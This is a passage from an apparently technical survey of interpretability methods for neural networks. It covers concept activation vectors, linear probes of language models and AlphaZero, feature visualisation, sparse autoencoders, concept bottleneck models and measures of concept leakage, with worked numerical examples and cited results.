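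They also ran a small experiment to compare the scores with independent evidence from the networks' behaviour. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions gave an approximate measure of how much each network relied on the picture itself. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score of the picture were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

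Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores. For grade 1, one kind of aneurysm also had a fairly high score, although it is more typical of grade 2. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The result suggested that the network used this sign in a way that specialists would reject, and a doctor who saw it said that she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight for grade 1.

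### Where the derivative can mislead

The direction may include more than the named concept. Suppose that the photographs used to find the animal direction are the unbalanced ones, in which animal and background agree 90% of the time. The correlation between c and s is then 0.8. Ridge regression with a penalty of λ = 0.1 per example gives

w ≈ (0.81, 0.14)

The penalty is lower when some of the weight is spread onto the background. The derivative along this direction, scaled to length 1, is about 0.34 for every photograph, so the TCAV score for the animal is 1 even though the network does not use the animal. Repeating the procedure with new random photographs would not help if the camels still stood in the desert, because the direction would tilt towards the background each time. With balanced photographs, w has no background component and the derivative is zero.

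A derivative also describes only the effect of a tiny change. If a later layer switches sharply from "no camel" to "camel" as c passes zero, the derivative is close to zero at both c = −1 and c = +1, even though changing c from one value to the other reverses the answer. The TCAV score can also overstate a concept's effect, because it counts a positive derivative of 0.001 the same as one of 10. Kim and colleagues note that one could take the derivative's size into account, but to find out what the whole concept does, researchers have to erase or replace it in the activations.

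Gradients can also show that decodability and sensitivity change differently during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through 19 stages of training in two language models. At each stage they calculated how much of the gradient of the training loss lay in the directions used by a concept's probe. They compared this with the share expected for random directions and subtracted the result for a control task. This measure had its first clear peak before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For parts of speech it then fell, while the probe continued to do well. A fall doesn't mean that the model stopped using the concept, because the loss measures errors and the remaining errors may have had other causes.

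### Maps of places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark extended the idea of a learned axis to a map of the world. They ran place names through Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. One ridge probe predicted latitude and longitude together. When they plotted held-out places at their predicted coordinates, the continents were recognisable. Other probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when a newspaper published a headline.

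These are the results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. For each place or event, the error is the fraction of the others whose predictions land closer to its true position than its own prediction does. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5.

| Names | Number | R² | Error, ordinary split | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
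| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did barely better, and on New York they did worse (0.312). Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name noticeably lowered the scores.

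Because the probe was trained on real coordinates, it could produce a map from a model that has none, as Gurnee and Tegmark describe. The model might have a separate direction for each country, which records only whether a place is in that country. The probe could then store the geography in its own weights by assigning the latitude of France to the direction for France, and doing the same for every other country. This would put each place at the centre of its country. If 90% of the variation in latitude lay between countries and 10% within them (an invented split), the probe would reach an R² of 0.90 for latitude.

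They therefore trained probes with one country left out, tested them on that country, and repeated this for other countries. The last column of the table gives the average error. The error more than doubled for places in the world but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, which the probe converts into human coordinates. They add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders could give the same result. For New York, an error of 0.433 leaves little evidence of a map. The probes for dates did much better, and the error for historical figures hardly rose when a whole century was left out.

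All of this is evidence of encoding rather than use, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. They looked for evidence of use by searching for single neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons track location or date quite well by themselves, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as very strong evidence that the model "makes use of" the features. A neuron with such input weights shows that part of the model responds to the direction, which a probe can't show, but the model's answer may not depend on that neuron.

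An intervention by Gurnee and Tegmark is more relevant to whether the model uses these features. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they held one time neuron at a range of values while the model completed sentences about the year in which a work was written. This tests whether that neuron affects the date the model gives, but not whether the model uses a world map to answer questions about distance or direction. They only conjecture that these features belong to a larger model of the world used for inference.

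### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A language model could have learned geography from the many texts about places. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, is a harder test of whether a network arrives at human concepts, because it learned only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for concepts that human chess players had developed independently.

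They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, which scores features such as material, mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They took positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. For concepts with continuous values, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the examples so that a probe could not score well by always giving the more common answer.

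AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of every block at many stages of the network's training, from random weights up to a million steps. A penalty pushed most of each probe's weights to zero. Their *what-when-where plots* show the probe's accuracy for each concept as a surface over training step and depth in the network. The axes have a fixed meaning, unlike those of a scatterplot of activations, and readers can compare one layer or stage with another. The test positions also stay the same, so a change in accuracy must come from the network.

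Their first control was a probe on the raw input, and many concepts were easier to predict from the hidden layers than from the input. The input has 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers, fewer than half the number of activations in a block, so this difference in size could explain some of the hidden layers' advantage. The comparison with early stages of training controls for size, since the untrained network has just as many activations.

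The other control was a random concept that assigned a new random number to each position. No probe can predict such numbers on held-out positions, so apparent success would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as test data leaking into training. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a fixed random label that a probe can memorise. A comparable test for chess would use a random function of the pieces, such as one based on a fixed random score for each piece on each square.

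McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts became predictable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results. The probes did not recover the concepts completely, so the network's knowledge only partly overlaps with the human concepts.

These findings show that AlphaZero encodes much of what chess players know. McGrath and colleagues also address whether the network uses this knowledge, by predicting its evaluation of a position from a set of human concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. But this is a regression of outputs on properties of the board, and an output can follow a concept closely because both depend on something else, as with the unbalanced camel photographs. McGrath and colleagues say that their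 probes measure correlation, not causation.

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore searched AlphaZero for new concepts without using labels. It reports that AlphaZero's games contain features that are missing from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the new concepts, to see whether people could understand and apply them.

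### Predicting the activations from the concepts

Probe scores for different concepts are hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary probes on wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. In the best layer for each task, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher score for speakers does not show that the speaker matters more to the representation, because the tasks differ in difficulty and a concept can be easy to read from a small part of the activations.

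Shen and colleagues reversed the direction. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activation vector from a list of known features: the speaker, the speech sounds, acoustic measurements such as pitch, the grammar of the sentence, and the words. It is a ridge regression, and its error is the share of the variance that it fails to explain:

unexplained variance = 1 − R²

They then remove one set of features, retrain and see how much the error rises. The increase measures what that set contributes beyond all the others, on the same scale for every set.

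In the original network and in a version trained further to transcribe speech, removing information about the speaker raised the error less than removing the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements did, even though the speaker was easier to decode. In a version trained to recognise speakers, the top layers contained almost no information except about the speaker. Removing it left nearly all the variance unexplained, while removing the speech sounds had little effect. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in those layers more often than a simple baseline could.

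The method also helps when concepts are correlated. A probe for grammar may rely on the identity of the words, which is the problem that control tasks address. Shen and colleagues found that removing information about grammar raised the error in wav2vec2 and the language model BERT, even when information about the words remained. Grammar therefore contributed separately, though less than the words did.

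An encoding probe can also understate a feature's importance when features are correlated. For the activation vector (c, s), removing the animal feature from the probe raises the unexplained variance from 0 to 0.5 if the photographs are balanced. If animal and background agree 90% of the time, the rise is only 0.18, because the background feature predicts part of what the animal feature did. Removing the background feature instead gives the same result, so neither rise includes the variance that both features can explain. Shen and colleagues also remove pairs of feature sets together, which helps to reveal this shared contribution. They warn that the ranking depends on which features are included and how detailed each set is.

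The size of a concept's contribution to the activations also does not show whether the network uses the concept. In the camel network with the activation vector (0.1c, s), an encoding probe would show that the animal contributes almost nothing, although the answer depends only on the animal.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, raised the score of a toxicity probe and which raised the score of the next token. Removing the features that raised only the probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the predicted tokens. When they removed the features that raised only the token's score, every prediction changed, but this barely changed the probe's score, which was 101.8.

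The result is less clear-cut than it looks, because the first group excluded, by design, any feature found to matter for the next token. Removing the features that the two lists shared lowered the probe's score by 66 points and changed 38% of the tokens. A model might also recognise an insult now and act on it several words later, which a test of one token would miss. Still, Palit and colleagues show that much of what makes a concept readable can be removed without changing the model's next word.

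## Images and examples of what single units and learned features respond to

Researchers can pick a unit, look at what activates it, and then name it, whereas a probe starts from a named concept. Unless the designers assigned the unit a concept in advance, the name is a guess about how the unit behaves on every possible input, based on a few pictures or texts.

### Synthesising an image that activates a unit

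In *activation maximisation*, also called feature visualisation, an algorithm constructs an input that makes the unit's activation as high as possible. If a(x) is the activation for image x, the algorithm looks for

x* = the x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

The optimisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps, while the network's weights stay fixed. A regulariser R(x), with strength λ, penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Without it, the result is often a noisy pattern that means nothing to a person.

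The regulariser is itself prior knowledge about how images look, and it can hide part of what the unit detects. Suppose that a unit in a network for eye scans responds equally to a broad pale patch and to a pattern of tiny dots. Let p and q be the amounts of patch and dots in the image, so that the activation is p + q. If the penalty is nine times as strict on fine detail, the algorithm maximises

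p + q − ½(p² + 9q²)

and the best image has p = 1 and q = 1/9. The patch appears nine times as strongly as the dots, and a doctor would probably name the unit after the patch alone.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the picture can be completely unrelated to what the unit normally does. They modified Inception-V1, a network that classifies photographs. It has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image made by activation maximisation, and wired up three new units in a way that amounts to

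B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. It adds units that stay silent on photographs and switch on only at the extreme activations that synthetic images reach. In another network, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly identical pictures and left the accuracy unchanged.

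Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared the activations for synthetic images of a class with those for photographs of the same class, layer by layer. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third. Some of the gap may come from the surroundings, because photographs of cats also share sofas and lawns that a synthetic image may lack. The check also covered only last-layer units and one visualisation method. Even so, the synthetic images lacked the resemblance to real photographs that good pictures of a class should show at least in the middle layers.

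Even a perfect visualisation shows only the top of a unit's range. Take two units whose single input x runs from 0 to 1:

f(x) = x¹⁰⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰

Suppose two functions, f and g, both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 f is almost 0 and g is almost 1. Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess 0.5 for the value at x = 0.5, which is wrong by nearly 0.5 for both functions. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the extremes give no better guarantee for neural networks in general, or even for functions known to be monotonic or convex. This is a worst-case result, so the visualisation of a particular unit may still be informative. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence such as real examples.

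### Listing the inputs that activate a unit most

To study a unit through its top-activating examples, a researcher runs a dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by the unit's activation, and looks for something that the first ten or so have in common. These examples are real inputs, so no regulariser has shaped them. But ten sentences out of 200,000 are only the top 0.005%, and the rest may follow a different pattern.

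What a neuron appears to respond to can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied the 768-neuron final layer of the language model BERT, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of a song. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with a date, and in online novels, to sentences that described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

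To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and for 33 random directions in activation space, and added 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random or top-activating. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

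Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a unit represents a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to how the sentences are arranged in the space. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so when one lies far out in some direction, its neighbours tend to lie there too. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each has different sentences at its edge. Annotators also contribute to the illusion. In a further 38% of the random sets, only one of the two annotators saw a pattern, so about half of the random sets looked meaningful to at least one of them.

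Some directions keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. That is still far more than chance, since a random order of five groups is steady in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases in one collection and almost never in four independent ones. This method uses the whole range of activations and can find directions that a list of ten sentences would miss.

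Researchers who rely on top examples have argued that their own studies are less prone to the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that predict one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than most. It also draws on many text collections, and each neuron's listed top examples come from at least two of them. But it notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. Similarly, mixing notes from two hospitals would not rule out the illusion, because one hospital could supply nearly all the top examples. Listing each hospital's top examples separately would reveal this.

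### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have units, by giving each concept its own direction and activating only a few at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to recover these directions without labels. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and rebuilds x from it:

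z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f can be the function that sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in a large dictionary, and the corresponding entry of z gives the strength of that *feature* in the input. Training minimises, on average over the inputs,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity term, penalises active features. Some versions limit the number of active features instead of penalising them. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero.

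Researchers then label each feature from the inputs that activate it most, often using a language model, so the labels inherit the weaknesses of top examples. The sparsity term adds a problem that matters for ontologies. Suppose that a network represents "lung disease" and "pneumonia" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and that a note about pneumonia contains both with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the note equally well with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The dictionary with the lowest penalty may therefore have a "lung disease" feature that activates for asthma and bronchitis but not for pneumonia. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, known as feature absorption, among the documented limitations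 of the method. The top examples would support the label "lung disease" without revealing the exception.

### Readable features from random networks

If features reflect what a network has learned, an autoencoder should find far fewer readable ones in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the finished models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

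A language model used examples to write a description of each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. Given only the description, it then judged whether the highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The control scored near chance.

A possible explanation is that random layers preserve the order already present in text. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ aⱼfⱼ, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

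Wx = Σ aⱼ(Wfⱼ)

The directions change, but the coefficients aⱼ stay the same, and most of them are still zero. Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with nonlinear steps may even increase this sparsity, but they do not determine the cause. Similarly, the untrained network of Rauber and colleagues kept handwritten digits apart because the digits already looked different.

Many features of the random networks respond to a single token, such as "papers" or "trainers", which makes them easy to describe. But the descriptions can sound more abstract than the features are. In one fully randomised model, the texts that most activated one feature mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the film character Tony Stark. The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority, although the active token in all three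 texts was "Stark".

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, and some features responded to many different tokens while still fitting their descriptions. Random networks did not produce such features. Heap and colleagues also cite Bricken and others, who found that description scores did separate trained from random transformers with only one layer, and Karvonen and others, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. So a high average description score can't establish that training produced the features, but a comparison with a random network can reveal real differences if the measure can detect them.

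### Do dictionary features beat random ones?

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were mostly the common ones. If the same holds for a diagnosis model, features for rare diseases are the most likely to be missing.

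They then trained autoencoders on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 features to represent activation vectors of 2,304 numbers. In some versions, they fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. The table gives their results for one type of autoencoder with about 160 active features per token. "One-feature probe" is the accuracy of a probe that sees only the feature most closely associated with a concept, where guessing would give 0.5. "Editing" measures whether swapping features changes one fact in the model's answers without changing others.

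| Autoencoder | Variance explained | One-feature probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder weights random and fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The labels of the fully trained features scored 0.90 on average, and those of features kept near their starting directions scored 0.88. With random encoder weights, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

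Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, which is too strong. Across 30 comparisons in two language models, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance every time, and they did significantly better with the one-feature probe in 21 cases and at editing in 20.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Let r and f be unit vectors at right angles, where r is a random starting direction and f is the direction of a real concept. The vector 0.8r + 0.6f meets this limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. This baseline could therefore have learned a great deal about real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit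 of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a concept. With that limit, the probe scored 0.637 and editing scored 0.681.

In a cleaner test with fully fixed random directions, editing got clearly worse, but the one-feature probe's score fell by only 0.03. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so finding one that matches "pneumonia" is weak evidence that the network has a pneumonia feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

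### What a good label has to predict

A label is useful if someone who knows only the label can predict the activation on inputs that weren't used to choose it. Korznikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which one language model wrote a label from up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly. Another model used the label to sort 100 texts, of which 50 activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 were random texts that did not activate it. This test covers more than the strongest activations, but random texts rarely contain the things that usually accompany a concept.

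In the camel example, suppose again that animal and background agree in 90% of photographs, and that a unit with activation s + 0.1c responds mainly to the desert. Its activation is 1.1 for a camel in the desert, 0.9 for a desert without a camel, −0.9 for a camel elsewhere and −1.1 for neither. All the top examples are camels in the desert, so "camel" seems a reasonable label. In a test with 50 photographs that activate the unit and 50 random ones that do not, this label correctly predicts whether the unit activates for about 90 of the 100. It is wrong for every photograph in which animal and background disagree, whereas the label "desert" is always right.

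The test set should include inputs where the concept is absent but the things that usually occur with it are present, and inputs where the concept appears without them. For a feature labelled "pneumonia", these could be notes about patients with fever, a cough and antibiotics for some other illness, and notes that describe pneumonia without using the word. A note that says "no sign of pneumonia" helps to show whether the feature responds to the disease or to the word. Researchers should also score simpler alternative labels, such as "the word pneumonia", on the same notes, and repeat the procedure with a random network and a random dictionary. Even a label that passes all these tests describes only when the feature is active, because a feature can match a concept's direction without having the concept's effect on the output.

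## Networks whose hidden units are named after concepts

Designers can assign a concept to a hidden unit before training and use the training method or the wiring to try to make the unit represent that concept. Anyone can then plot the units by name, without a probe or a projection. The plot can still mislead, because a unit may also carry information beyond the concept it is named after.

### Concept bottleneck models

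A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x))

For an X-ray of a knee, the encoder g turns the image x into scores ĉ = g(x), one for each concept on a list that includes "bone spurs". The classifier f turns the scores into a prediction of how severe the arthritis is. Training requires the true concepts c of each image as well as its label y. If L_c is the error on the concepts and L_y the error on the label, there are three ways to train the two parts:

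- **Independent:** g minimises L_c(g(x), c), and f minimises L_y(f(c), y). The classifier learns from the true concepts and never sees the encoder's scores.
- **Sequential:** g is the same as before, but f minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y), so the classifier learns from the encoder's scores.
- **Joint:** g and f together minimise λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y). Errors on the label can now change the concept scores, and a small λ gives the concepts little weight.

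In the 2020 experiments, all three versions predicted the label about as well as ordinary networks. A doctor who disagrees with a score can overwrite it, for example by setting "bone spurs" to 1, and the classifier then recomputes its answer. The classifier receives information about the image only through the scores, so they certainly affect its output. However, they may also contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

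### Concept whitening

Concept whitening gives names to the axes of an ordinary hidden layer. For activation vectors x with mean μ and covariance matrix C, it computes

z = QᵀC^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Multiplying by C^(−1/2) removes all correlations between the axes and gives each axis a variance of 1. Q is a rotation, which preserves both properties. Training adjusts Q so that the example inputs for each concept, such as photographs of camels, have the highest possible average value on that concept's axis.

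In the camel network, suppose that animal and background agree in 90% of the photographs, so c and s have a correlation of 0.8. If only the animal gets a named axis, that axis equals c exactly. The other axis becomes r = (s − 0.8c)/0.6, which is uncorrelated with c. The network's output was 2s, and in the new coordinates this is

2s = 1.6c + 1.2r

The animal axis now has a weight of 1.6, although the network's output still depends only on the background. Moving a point along this axis with r fixed also changes s, because s = 0.8c + 0.6r. The axis's name and values are correct, but it affects the output only through the background.

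If the desert also gets a named axis, the two axes cannot both match their concepts exactly, because the concepts are correlated and the axes must be uncorrelated. The best rotation gives each axis a correlation of about 0.89 with its own concept and 0.45 with the other one. This is a problem for an ontology, whose concepts are often correlated because one includes the other, as when every case of pneumonia is also a case of lung disease.

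### Pathway networks

Pathway networks get their unit names from the wiring. Some have more than one layer of pathways and reproduce a whole hierarchy, from genes through narrow pathways to broad biological processes. Designers can start with a fully connected layer and apply a mask:

h = φ((M ∘ W)x + b)

M is the table of 1s and 0s that records the known relations, and ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, so missing connections always have a weight of zero. The layer applies a simple function, φ, to each sum.

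In P-NET, which predicts whether a prostate cancer has spread, each gene unit receives three inputs: whether the gene has a mutation, extra copies or missing copies. According to *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, P-NET's developers built its pathway layers by starting with the broadest processes in Reactome, a pathway database, and adding a layer for each level of narrower pathways until they reached a chosen depth. Where a branch of the database was too short, they filled the gap with dummy units. DrugCell, which predicts drug response, instead uses connections that skip layers, and it gives each pathway six units.

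These networks are usually trained without labels for their pathways, so training does not require the unit named "DNA repair" to measure DNA repair. In a bottleneck model, by contrast, concept labels give the target value for each score.

### How irrelevant concepts can predict the label

*Leakage* is information about the label that the concept scores contain and the true concepts do not. Suppose that a model for knee X-rays has only two concepts, "left knee" and "right knee". Half of the patients have arthritis, and it is equally common on both sides, so the true concepts are useless for predicting it. The encoder gives these scores:

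| X-ray | "Left knee" | "Right knee" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, arthritis | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Left, healthy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right, arthritis | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Right, healthy | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Rounding the scores gives the correct side every time, and a plot coloured by side shows two clean groups. But a linear classifier that predicts "arthritis" whenever their sum is above 1 is also right every time. If a doctor replaces the scores with the true values, 1 and 0, the sum is 1 for every patient, so the classifier makes the same prediction for everyone and is right half the time.

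Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about the label. Knowing only the side of the knee leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the scores as well leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Joint training can favour such scores, since they make the concepts slightly less accurate but remove the error on the label. Sequential training doesn't push the encoder towards them, but the encoder's scores may still differ between healthy and arthritic knees, for example because arthritis makes the image harder to read. The classifier can learn to use that difference.

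Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the leak in this example. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounded scores still leaked, though less. This can happen if the encoder makes more mistakes for patients with one label than for those with the other. With independent training, the classifier learns only from the true concepts, so it can't learn to use those mistakes.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a different remedy. An ordinary bottleneck model learns to predict each concept from its score, and the paper's "minimal" version also learns to predict the score from the concept. The knee scores would be hard to predict this way, because the "left knee" score can be 0.8 or 0.9 for the same true value.

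### Which part of the image does a score depend on?

Even a score without leakage may be correct for the wrong reason. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined concept encoders with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. They found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images, even though the encoders predicted them accurately. Changing the pixels and seeing how the score changes is a more direct test, because saliency maps depend on the method that produces them.

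*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether encoders predict each concept only from its local region, the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it. A good encoder should ignore everything else. The first tests used artificial images of up to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so none could help to predict another, and the encoders identified all of them perfectly.

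An algorithm then searched for the changes outside a shape's region that would alter the shape's score the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score changed by an average of at least 0.4 for every encoder and over 0.9 for encoders with seven layers. Greater depth increased the change even when the number of weights stayed the same. But these are worst-case results, and the altered images may not resemble any in the data. In a milder test of a seven-layer model, masking a shape changed its score by 0.50, while masking an unrelated shape changed it by 0.05.

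The milder test gave worse results on photographs. Raman and colleagues used a collection of bird photographs in which the concepts are properties such as wing colour. Blacking out the relevant body part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. Hiding a bird's tail could leave the score for tail colour unchanged, because the encoder inferred the colour from the head and body. For everyday scenes, with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon", the corresponding changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

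An encoder cannot learn to distinguish two concepts that always have the same labels in its training data. For example, if every red fruit in a dataset is a cherry and every other fruit is neither red nor round, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" have the same labels. Raman and colleagues compared pictures with the same true value of a concept and recorded how far apart their scores for it could be. This difference shrank as the training data included more combinations of concepts. A plot of tail colour scores may therefore look right for ordinary birds even if the encoder never uses the tail, but the scores would be wrong for a bird whose tail does not match its body.

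### Measuring leakage

Accuracy can't reveal leakage, as the knee example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a score for each concept, called concepts-task leakage:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

CTL compares how much information the predicted and true versions of concept i each give about the label. In the knee example, either predicted score alone determines the label and neither true concept gives any information about it, so CTL is 1 for both concepts. A similar measure, interconcept leakage, tests whether the predicted scores predict each other better than the true concepts predict each other.

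To test the measures, Parisini and colleagues replaced all the concept scores with the true values and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell below that of a classifier trained on the true concepts. Two models trained on the same artificial data had nearly identical accuracy, at 99.3% and 99.5% for the concepts and 99.0% and 99.1% for the label. When given the true concepts, one matched the reference classifier and the other fell 30 points short. The model that fell short used scores without upper or lower limits, which leave more room for extra information than scores between 0 and 1.

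Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure of leakage, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older measure was also clearly above zero for independently trained models with rounded scores, which have no leakage by construction. Giving the concepts more weight in joint training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues note that a large shortfall proves leakage, but that leakage can also be present when the shortfall is small.

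CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only appears when two scores are combined. Makonnen and colleagues' measure takes all the scores together, but it is harder to estimate. They compare a classifier trained to predict the label from the true concepts with another trained to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. On artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell. However, some estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier. They have not yet shown how well the measure works on real datasets.

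### Random strings as concepts

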